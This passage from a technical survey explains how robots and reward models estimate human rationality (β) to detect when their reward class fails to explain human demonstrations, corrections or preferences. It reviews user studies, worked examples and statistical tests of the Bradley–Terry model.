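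Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots whose β was fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people avoided a spill, the adaptive robot generally stayed further from them than the other two did and finished sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. The people in these recordings could not react to the robot, so the results may differ in a shared room.

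Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run the same joint inference over goals and β on a graphics processor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their robot updates its predictions 125 times a second and can track several people at once.

The reason for a low β hardly matters for avoiding collisions. A distracted person and a person avoiding a spill are both hard to predict, so the robot should keep clear of both. The reason matters much more for reward learning, which tries to infer what the person wants from their behaviour.

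### Inferring β and the reward together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, adapted this method to reward learning, building on their 2018 work with the robot arm that knows about the table but not about the person beside it. They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so people prefer low costs. The cost of a movement is a weighted sum of features,

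C(u; θ) = θ₁·Φ₁(u) + θ₂·Φ₂(u) + …,

where u is the person's input, Φᵢ(u) is the total of feature i along the resulting movement, and θ is the list of weights. The likelihood of an input is the Boltzmann-rational formula with costs in place of rewards:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β·C(u; θ)) / Σ exp(−β·C(u′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the inputs u′ the person could have given, and becomes an integral when those form a continuous range. The robot starts with a belief b(θ, β), which is a probability for each pair of weights and confidence. After each input it computes

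b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β)·b(θ, β) / Σ P(u | θ′, β′)·b(θ′, β′),

summing over all pairs θ′ and β′.

The robot then finds the most probable β for each θ. If that value is below a threshold ε for every θ in the class, the robot raises a flag, because the person's input looks close to random under even the best available reward.

Joint inference also limits the damage from input that the robot cannot explain. An input that fits only random choice (β = 0) does not change the probabilities of the different values of θ.

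The threshold has a meaning only if θ has a fixed length. Multiplying every weight by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves β·C, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. The robot could otherwise explain the same behaviour with a high β and small weights or with a low β and large weights. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. Bobu and colleagues fix it by requiring θ₁² + θ₂² + … = 1, so that θ represents only the relative importance of the features and β sets the overall scale.

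Even with unit length, β depends on the units of measurement. If an engineer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, the penalty for a given distance rises a hundredfold, and β for a reward that depends only on distance falls a hundredfold. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat only relative values of β as informative, and suggest setting ε by simulating a few movements that the class can explain and a few that it cannot.

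When the model is wrong, the joint posterior still converges on its closest member, so the method detects the error when that member predicts nearly random behaviour. The robot would flag the three-item cycle, whose best fit corresponds to β = 0, but it would also flag a group of people with no preferences.

### A case with three options

A small example shows what the flag detects and which cases it fails to distinguish. The class contains only two reward functions. Options A, B and C have rewards of 0, −1 and −1 under the first, and −1, 0 and −1 under the second. The person picks C every time.

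Under either reward, the probability of picking C is

exp(−β) / (1 + 2·exp(−β)).

At β = 0 this is 1/3, and at β = 2 it is about 0.107. The six picks together are therefore about 940 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 2, whichever reward the robot considers, so the robot raises the flag.

The two rewards explain each pick equally well, so their probabilities stay equal throughout. A learner with β fixed at 2 would therefore learn nothing from the picks. Mixing the two rewards would not help either, because C has the highest cost under any mixture with positive weights. If the class allowed negative weights, it could explain C as the choice of someone who wanted both costs to be high. Bobu and colleagues allowed only positive weights in their demonstration experiments, so their class could explain less behaviour.

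A second person chooses at random and happens to pick each option twice. The best estimate of β under both rewards is again 0, so the robot's estimate is the same for someone with no aim and for someone with a firm aim that the class leaves out.

The sequence of picks does distinguish them. A person choosing at random among three options picks the same one six times in a row with probability 3 × (1/3)⁶ = 1/243, or about 0.4%. This calculation is a small predictive check on the robot's best explanation, random choice. Three identical picks would be weak evidence against random choice, which produces them one time in nine.

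Repetition rules out independent random choices, but it doesn't show that the person wants C. They may habitually take whatever is on the right, or may not have noticed A and B.

### Demonstrations from twelve people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup past a laptop, from a shelf to just above a table. The robot's reward class had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from the laptop. In each of four scenarios, the researchers chose which aspect of the task the participants should care about and told them, so the researchers knew whether the reward class included that aspect.

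| What people tried to do | In the class? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β for the correct reward in 10 of 12 cases | Correct reward, with a lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every reward | Low β for every reward |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some cases, low β for every reward in others | Low β, slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
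| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct reward, with a fairly high β |

The first two scenarios went as the researchers had predicted. But the most probable β for the laptop task fell from 100 with one good demonstration to about 1 with all 12, because two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. The estimate of β can therefore vary widely with who is teaching even when the class is correct, and a threshold between 1 and 100 would have raised a false alarm on the combined data.

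The method failed in the third scenario. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently interpreted these demonstrations as attempts to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short path that avoided their body, and these demonstrations gave low values of β. Combining the two groups lowered the robot's confidence, but only because some people happened to avoid their body without also avoiding the laptop. RESET has the same weakness when features are correlated.

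In the fourth scenario, the class contained the right feature, but the robot calculated it differently from how people understood it. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal movement took the cup straight down and then along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which felt more natural. The robot classified their demonstrations as noisy, although they were consistent with one another.

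Several shortcuts made this inference feasible. Each weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gives 19 distinct sets of weights, and β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100. The robot could compute the whole posterior over these 171 pairs, but the number of pairs grows very quickly as features are added. The robot also replaced the integral over all possible movements with a sample of 1,500, each optimal for randomly chosen weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling has no theoretical justification. As a result of it, β = 0 means choosing at random among movements that are each optimal for some reward in the class, rather than among all possible movements.

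They also judged the results by the shape of the posterior rather than by a fixed threshold. The study therefore shows how β responds to misfit but gives no rates of false alarms or missed misfits.

### Estimating β from wasted effort

Physical corrections are harder because the robot must respond while the person is still pushing, and computing the full joint posterior takes too long. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues found a shortcut that estimates β without knowing θ.

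When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The model assumes that people dislike effort, so the total cost is

θ₁·Φ₁ + θ₂·Φ₂ + … + λ·‖u‖²,

where ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push and λ sets the cost of effort. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then looks for an easy push that achieves it. All the pushes that would produce the same change have the same feature costs. When the robot compares the actual push with these alternatives, the feature costs cancel, θ disappears, and only effort remains.

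Let u* be the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. To make the integral over alternatives manageable, the robot approximates it with a bell curve centred on u*, which becomes narrower as β grows. For a push with k dimensions, the log-likelihood of β is then

(k/2)·log β − β·λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant.

Its slope with respect to β is k/(2β) − λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²). Setting the slope to zero gives the estimate

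β̂ = k / (2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The difference ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the wasted effort, and doubling it halves β̂.

Suppose λ = 1, pushes have two dimensions, down and sideways, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. One person pushes down with strength 1 and sideways with strength 0.3. The sideways part doesn't change the height, so the wasted effort is 0.09 and β̂ is about 11. Another person, who wants the arm further from her body, pushes sideways with strength 3 and accidentally pushes down with strength 1. Her wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is about 0.11. Both pushes lower the arm by the same amount, so a standard learner would draw the same conclusion from each.

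### How the estimate scales learning

A standard learner changes its weights in proportion to the change in features:

new θ = old θ − α·(Φ after the push − Φ before),

where α is the learning rate. If a push lowers the arm, the robot concludes that height is more costly than it thought. Bobu and colleagues multiply this change by a number w between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ − α·w·(Φ after the push − Φ before).

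Here w is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. At w = 1 the robot learns as usual, and at w = 0 it keeps its old weights.

The robot calculates w using the values of β̂ that are typical of pushes it can and cannot explain. To find these values, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted a chi-squared curve to the β̂ values in each group. The robot begins with even odds and applies Bayes' rule. If a value of β̂ is four times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, the probability that the robot understands the push falls from one half to one fifth. The final value of w also depends on how well the change in features fits each possibility. Because this calculation uses the new weights, the robot must solve the equation numerically.

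The labelled pushes make the choice of λ harmless, since λ scales the estimates in the calibration data and in later use by the same factor. They also help set another constant, which describes how widely the features vary in pushes the robot cannot explain. If that constant is far too large or far too small, w approaches 1 for every push and the robot never detects a misfit. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration, so a robot with a new set of features needs new labelled pushes.

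### Testing the estimate on recorded pushes

The calibration data came from another 12 people, who each pushed on a robot arm carrying a cup to correct its motion. The researchers told them to adjust the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. Bobu and colleagues then computed β̂ with different subsets of the features included in the robot's model, so the same push could be an example of a correction that the model could explain under one subset and could not explain under another.

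β̂ was significantly higher for pushes that the robot could explain (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Estimates for the other pushes clustered near zero. Those pushes still changed the features that the robot did know about, so a robot that learned from all of them would have acquired preferences that nobody had expressed.

The small p-value shows that the two averages differ, but it doesn't show that β̂ can reliably classify a single push. An F-value of 9.91 with 521 residual degrees of freedom means the distinction accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ that other terms in the analysis leave unexplained. That figure may understate how useful β̂ is, because the estimates are so unevenly distributed. But β̂ for the explained pushes varied widely with how well people pushed, and a clumsy push about something the robot understands can have the same β̂ as a skilful push about something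 it doesn't.

### Correcting a robot that is learning

In the main user study, the robot learned from pushes in real time. Twelve new participants, aged 18 to 30 and recruited on campus, each worked with two versions of the robot without knowing how either worked. One version treated every push as fully informative, as standard methods do. The other estimated β and used the estimate to scale its learning.

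In two of the four tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's class of rewards included the relevant feature in one task of each kind and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured regret as the gap between the features of the path they had asked for and those of the path the robot took.

When the class lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). Its weights also changed less during learning (p = 0.0025), whereas the standard robot's weights oscillated as people tried to undo its mistakes. When the class contained the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.9991).

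Participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale:

| Questions about | F | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot completed the task as they wanted | 0.88 | 0.348 |
| Whether the robot understood what they wanted | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Whether the robot learned things they had not intended | 9.15 | 0.0046 |

People noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding them. This makes sense, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but does not teach it the missing feature. The p-value of 0.0046 for the difference in unintended learning does not match the reported degrees of freedom (1 and 7), which would give about 0.02, but the difference is significant at the 5% level either way.

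These results support the claim that ignoring poorly explained pushes reduces unintended learning, but only in simple tasks with a known cause of misfit. Twelve people, most with technical backgrounds, are too few to show how β varies across the population. The robot had only a few features to learn about. To measure regret, the researchers had to fix the true objective for each task and show participants both the faulty path and the desired one. People at home may be unsure what they want, change their minds during the task or try to correct two things at once. The calibration used pushes on the same arm carrying a cup, with the same kinds of correction, so it is unknown how well it would transfer to another robot or task.

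### Certainty about the wrong goal

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tested the same rule when a person steers a robot arm by remote control with the robot's help. The robot guesses which goal on a list the user is aiming for and blends its own commands with the user's. If the user's real goal is missing from the list, the robot may pull the arm towards a wrong one.

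The robot's probabilities for the listed goals don't show whether any of those goals explains the user's movements well, because the probabilities must sum to one. If the movements have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under one goal and 10⁻¹⁴ under the other, the first goal gets a posterior probability of 99.99%, although both explain the movements poorly. In a test where the arm moved directly towards an unlisted goal, the robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly approached 100%, but its estimates of β for both listed goals stayed low.

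These estimates have the same form as the one for pushes, with wasted cost in place of wasted effort:

β̂ = t·k / (2 × wasted cost),

where t is the number of time steps so far and k the number of dimensions of each action. The wasted cost is how much more the path will cost than the ideal path to that goal, assuming that the rest goes perfectly. Dividing it by t allows for the fact that people make more mistakes over a longer period. When β̂ is at most 1 for the most likely goal, the robot leaves the user in full control.

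Eleven people tried the system in a simulator, using a keyboard. On two tasks that were missing from the robot's list, they needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and made smaller errors (p = 0.005) than with a standard assistant, which kept steering them to the wrong place. On a task the robot knew, Zurek and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to show that any loss of performance relative to the standard assistant was within a stated margin. This is stronger evidence than the non-significant difference in the corrections study.

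### Noise or an unmodelled aim

All these methods share the ambiguity of the three-option example. Zurek and colleagues note that an extremely clumsy user pursuing a known goal might look like someone pursuing a new one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a wrong reward class from a wrong behavioural model. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) still describes separating a robot's missing concepts from noise in human behaviour as a major obstacle to automatic detection.

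Repetition could help, but the flagging rule doesn't use it. Each poorly explained push lowers β in the same way, whether or not it resembles the one before. A robot could instead record the wasted part of each push and average it. Errors from clumsiness should point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the wasted parts should point the same way and add up if people all want the arm further from their body. A consistent direction could still have other explanations. A person may always push at an angle because of where they are standing. The people who lowered the cup gradually were also consistent, but the problem there was the robot's definition of the feature.

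Another approach is to test a particular explanation of the low β. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has learned to avoid a laptop, which is then moved. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, β̂ is low because the learned feature still refers to the old position. The robot shifts the recorded path and the push to where the laptop used to be, and recalculates β̂ for each feature. If one of the new values is high, the robot has the right feature but has tied it to the wrong position. If they all stay low, the feature is probably missing, and the robot can ask the person to teach it a new one.

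In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, the method correctly linked the push to the laptop. It assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and it needs a threshold tuned in advance. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell whether β̂ is low because of the features or because people do not follow the Boltzmann-rational model.

A single β also does not show which part of the reward a person has taught badly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, in which case its weight θᵢ is near zero, or they may have been concentrating on the cup, in which case βᵢ is near zero. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢ·θᵢ, so they cannot distinguish the two cases,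 and fixing the length of θ no longer separates them.

Merker and colleagues therefore use the spread of each feature across demonstrations to decide which features to ask about. They compare the spread with simulations in which a robot either pursues or ignores the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes their later method, which uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons for the person to answer. Both methods start from a given list of candidate features, so they can find a feature that the person taught poorly but not one missing from the list.

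### Why richer classes need more varied data

According to Bobu and colleagues, the most serious limitation is that a wrong class may still explain a person's input fairly well, in which case the robot will mistake the misfit for slight noise. The more rewards a class contains, the more likely it is that one of them fits by accident. The log π reward is the extreme case because it can reproduce almost any policy.

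Adding one reward to the three-option example shows this. Under the new reward, A, B and C cost 1, 1 and 0. The person who always picks C now looks perfectly rational. Six picks of C are about 170 times as likely under this reward at β = 2 as under random choice, so the robot no longer raises a flag.

Suppose the person always picks the nearest option, and C has been nearest every time. The robot's conclusion is wrong, but a thousand more picks with the same arrangement would only strengthen it. If the robot rearranges the options so that each is nearest equally often, the person picks each a third of the time. None of the three rewards can explain that pattern, and the best estimate of β falls to 0 for all of them.

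Rearranging the options exposes the misfit, as it could for the peanut shopper, and a few arrangements are enough for a class of three rewards. A neural network that takes the options' positions as input could learn that the person prefers the nearest one, which would be correct here. But it could also learn many wrong rules that fit the arrangements it has seen, and each would give a high β until the robot met an arrangement where that rule failed. Bobu and colleagues expect that detecting misfit in such classes will take much more data, and more diverse data, than they used. They tested no more than a handful of features, so how much more is unknown.

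## What a robot can do after it detects a misfit

A low β for every reward in the class shows only that the robot's model explains the person badly. The robot can ignore the input, stop and ask, defer to the person, or enlarge the reward class. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing based on the setting. A robot carrying something with a person might stop and ask what the person meant, while a robot doing its own task nearby might ignore a push it can't explain and continue.

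The costs depend on whether the alarm is right:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | The robot discards a valid instruction, and the person must repeat it | The robot learns nothing false, but keeps doing what the person objected to |
| Stop and ask | The person loses time | The answer helps if the person knows what is missing and the robot can represent it |
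| Defer to the person | The robot withholds useful help and carries out the person's mistakes | The person gets no help, but the robot does not work against them |
| Enlarge the class | The person teaches something unnecessary, and later misfits become harder to detect | The robot can learn what the person wants, if they teach it well |

Ignoring a push costs less if the robot stores it, because it can then reinterpret the push once it has a better model.

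### Deferring to orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot should follow orders and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants. In the paper's model, the person orders an action at each step. The robot infers the weights of a reward function from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward, which may differ from the one ordered. Its "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward it earns, on average, than a robot that always obeys.

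A robot that always obeys loses reward if its model is correct and the person sometimes orders the wrong action. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that any robot whose estimate converges on the true weights eventually follows only optimal orders.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong features. Each step offered ten actions, each with ten randomly drawn features, and the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 (the paper uses the reciprocal, 2). A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, because it treated orders based on those features as mistakes. Its advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than one with the correct features, and its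 advantage still rose to the maximum. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

A robot that estimates reward weights by maximum likelihood will follow the first order it sees if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. One method for detecting missing features uses this property. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its estimate, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If the share it would have followed is not close to 100%, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

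The check can detect only orders that no weights could explain. A robot with a single feature can explain only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so it would fail the check quickly. But with randomly drawn features, nine are enough to make any of ten actions best under some weights, so a robot that lacked one of the ten features would pass every time. The check could never detect a misfit in pairwise comparisons, because some weights explain either choice whenever the options differ in any feature. It also examines each order separately, so it would miss contradictions between choices, such as the three-item cycle.

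Under this rule, a false alarm makes the robot lose its advantage permanently, because it never repeats the check. A correct alarm shows that features are missing but not which ones. Obedience can also be the wrong fallback. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

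### Deferring first, then learning a new goal

The shared-control system built by Zurek and colleagues gives the user more control as β̂, the estimate for the most likely goal, falls. The user's share of control is 1/β̂, capped at 1. At β̂ = 4, the user's commands count for a quarter of the movement and the robot's for three quarters.

Deferring protected participants from unwanted help, but they still gave the deferring robot low ratings for understanding, ease and usefulness on the two tasks missing from its list. They also gave low ratings on those tasks to the standard assistant and to a robot that gave no help.

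The robot therefore uses low confidence as a cue to learn. It asks for demonstrations, fits a cost function to them with a neural network, and adds the result to its list of goals. Participants gave five demonstrations of each of two missing tasks, reaching an unlisted place and pouring out a cup there. With these goals added, people pressed fewer keys than without help (p < 0.0001), and their ratings rose. The help also improved the pouring movement, but on the simpler reaching task it reduced only the effort.

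With this method, a robot can learn a goal or skill it didn't know, without anyone having to name it. But if a very clumsy user set off a false alarm, the robot would stop assisting them when they most needed it, and might then add a poor copy of a goal it already had.

### Teaching a missing feature

If the robot lacks only one feature, such as distance from a laptop, relearning the whole reward from demonstrations is inefficient, because a demonstration that keeps a cup away from the laptop might also come from someone who wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people teach the missing feature separately. When someone pushes the arm and β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for several "feature traces". In each trace, the person moves the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, such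 as from above the laptop outwards.

A neural network learns the feature from the order of positions along each trace. The feature's value is the score in a Bradley–Terry model, and training raises the probability that the earlier position in each pair scores higher than the later one. A trace with 30 positions contains 435 pairs, so even short traces supply a lot of data. Order alone would allow one trace to run from 1 to 0.6 and another from 0.3 to 0, so training also pushes the probability towards 50% for any two starting positions and any two end positions. This gives the traces a common scale.

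The robot adds the finished feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the push that triggered the request to update the weight.

Bobu and colleagues first tested the teaching method with an expert and a real robot arm. The robot learned most of the six features well from ten traces. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from the laptop, according to a longer account of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022). The hardest feature penalised passing over or between two objects, and the robot learned only its general shape. It learned the details when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, which suggests that the network had picked up accidental correlations in the data.

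They also compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on full demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward regardless of the amount of data (p < 0.0001). The rewards learned from demonstrations did not improve steadily as the number of demonstrations rose to ten.

Twelve people then used a mouse to teach three features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate on average than the experts' but far more accurate than an untrained network's. Rewards built on them beat the rewards that deep inverse reinforcement learning derived from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). When the robot started with no features and people had to teach every one, features taught by novices gave a less clear advantage.

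The method can add a feature that no engineer anticipated, but the person teaching it has to know what it is. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who pushes a robot at home may know only that its movement felt wrong. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The feature must also depend on the robot's inputs, which were the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. Temperature was not an input, so no trace could teach this robot to carry hot coffee more carefully than cold coffee.

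These experiments measured how well people could teach the robot, not how reliably β̂ triggered the request. If a clumsy push about height triggered it, a person might teach the robot height a second time. Milli and colleagues' simulations suggest that a surplus feature does little lasting harm to learning. But it makes later misfits harder to detect, as does any enlargement of the class. In their earlier work on estimating β, Bobu and colleagues warned that repeatedly enlarging the class risks overfitting to the latest input.

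As a safeguard, the robot could recalculate β̂ for the original push after adding the feature, which would take little extra work. If β̂ stayed low, the person had probably taught something other than what they were trying to correct. The published algorithm updates the weight without this check.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In their method, the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual version of the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays fixed, only the objects that moved can explain the edit. This resembles rearranging the shelf for the peanut shopper, but here the person with the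 preference chooses the rearrangement.

In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the robot moved in the traces, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the laptop moved instead, one model's learned feature was close to the true feature. Its inputs described the robot's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left had the same effect as moving the arm right. Two graph neural networks, which learn relations between objects, avoided too wide an area. The network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning could not link the feature to the laptop.

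Another test required the robot to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The graph networks did best at learning that a closed cup was harmless. But the traces in this test moved the robot, not the objects, so the result shows that including an object's attributes in the input helps, but it is not evidence about scene edits.

Scene edits, like feature traces, can teach a robot an unknown feature only if its inputs can express that feature. Ngui and colleagues specified each object's type and attributes by hand. They also generated all the traces themselves, so we don't know how well other people would do. Their method doesn't detect misfits, so it would need something like a low β̂ to prompt the person to start editing.

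### Asking about a feature the robot already has

Merker and colleagues address a narrower problem, where the robot's list includes the feature but the person's demonstrations neglected it. In simulations, their robot usually recovered the reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified as neglected than when it asked about random ones. When the list included irrelevant objects such as a fork, the language model GPT-5.2 first removed the features it classified as unimportant.

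Their user study tested how the robot should ask. Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug, after hearing that it should stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The robot's existing demonstrations neglected distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in the other. Each participant gave three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The researchers measured the change in the true reward of the movements the robot then preferred, as a fraction of the range across all test movements:

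| Condition | What the robot did before asking | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Gave no information | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Performed the movement it currently thought best | −0.016 |
| Explanation | Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Explanation did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), although the gain was only about 2% of the range. Most of the difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed people had concentrated on the named feature, so it gave that feature a high β and the others a low β. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

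The study therefore gives little evidence that explanations produce better demonstrations. Their main benefit was to let the robot reasonably assume which feature people were concentrating on. That assumption is safe only if the robot names the right feature, and the researchers ensured that it always did. If it named the wrong one, it would keep treating the person's neglect of the other feature as indifference, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

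When given an explanation, most participants reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot move they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Explanations did not significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them, while five preferred watching the robot. The wording was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show what distance was safe.

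## Tests of the Bradley–Terry model on real preference data

The reward models used to train language models usually learn from comparisons that many raters made earlier. Evidence of a misfit therefore has to come from those comparisons, whereas a robot can ask the person beside it a follow-up question. Most of these reward models assume Bradley–Terry preferences, and how well a dataset can test that assumption depends on which pairs the raters saw and how often.

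### When preferences have a Bradley–Terry form

A comparison dataset lists prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that an entry has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preferences exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

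P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that raters compare. The score of a response is then log h.

One way to meet this condition is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence between the two as a warning sign, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. When the draws are independent, a response's score is the log of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones, so a response three times as common among the chosen ones scores log 3, or about 1.1.

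The warning can be false, because a test that rejects independence does not reject the Bradley–Terry model. If raters see only pairs of similar length, for example, the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses are correlated, so independence fails, but the raters may still follow the model exactly. The theorem implies only that some other dataset, with independent responses, would show the same preferences.

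When no scores fit, training converges on the closest ones, and which scores are closest depends on which pairs raters see. This is because training minimises an average KL divergence that weights each pair by how often raters compare it. In the three-item cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, comparing all three pairs equally often gives equal scores. If raters compare A with B and B with C but never C with A, the fitted scores fall by 0.85 at each step from A to C. These scores reproduce both observed win rates exactly, but they predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

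Stable scores do not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences that had the same best-fitting scores, but only one set followed the model. As the data grew to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same values for both sets. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model but was still 6.6 points for the other.

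### Counting the restrictions

With m items there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability. As Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, explains, only differences between scores matter, so the analyst has to fix one score, for instance at zero. That leaves m − 1 free scores, and the number of testable restrictions is

m(m − 1)/2 − (m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2.

Three items give one restriction, four give three, and ten give 36.

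Cattelan reprints a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs. With six universities, the Bradley–Terry model places ten restrictions on the pairwise choice probabilities. Among students who stated a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59. The log-odds are about 0.72 in both cases, so the model predicts log-odds of 1.43 for London over Milan, or 81%. The actual result was 221 to 56, or 80%, so the model does well on this triple at least.

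If raters compare only some of the pairs, the number of restrictions is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus the number of separate groups of items linked by comparisons. A language-model dataset with 10,000 prompts and one pair of responses for each has 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0 restrictions, so a test can examine only the limits that the network places on the scores.

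Asking each rater to rank several responses produces more pairwise comparisons, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it cannot reveal one in the rater's judgements. Separate comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with A can reveal such a cycle.

### How much data the cycle needs

The three-item cycle has one restriction, so the test has one degree of freedom. Suppose raters compare each pair n times. The best fit predicts n/2 wins for each item in each pair, but one item wins 0.7n. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over both outcomes of all three pairs. At the true win rates it equals

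3 × [(0.2n)²/(0.5n) + (0.2n)²/(0.5n)] = 0.48n.

This departure reaches the 5% cut-off of 3.84 at n = 8, where the test would detect the cycle about half the time. For 80% power, the departure has to reach about 7.85, which takes 17 comparisons of each pair, or 51 in all. If the cycle is weaker and each item beats the next only 55% of the time, the departure is 0.03n, and 80% power takes about 260 comparisons of each pair.

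A general test also loses power as the number of restrictions grows. Suppose seven items are added to the three in the 70% cycle, and every other pair splits evenly. The departure is still 0.48n, but with 36 restrictions the cut-off rises to 51, and 80% power requires about 55 comparisons of each pair. An analyst who already suspected A, B and C could test only those three items and reach the same power with 17 comparisons per pair.

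These numbers are based on the assumption that comparisons are independent. Cattelan warns that judgements by the same person may not be. In an extreme case, 20 raters each compare the same pair ten times and never change their minds. The 200 answers then carry only as much information as 20, and a test that treats them as independent will reject a correct model far too often.

### The smallest misfit a test can find

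Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, asked how large a misfit must be before a test can detect it reliably, whatever its pattern. They measure the misfit by roughly the root-mean-square gap between the true win probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. With m items and n comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable misfit is proportional to

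1/√(m·n).

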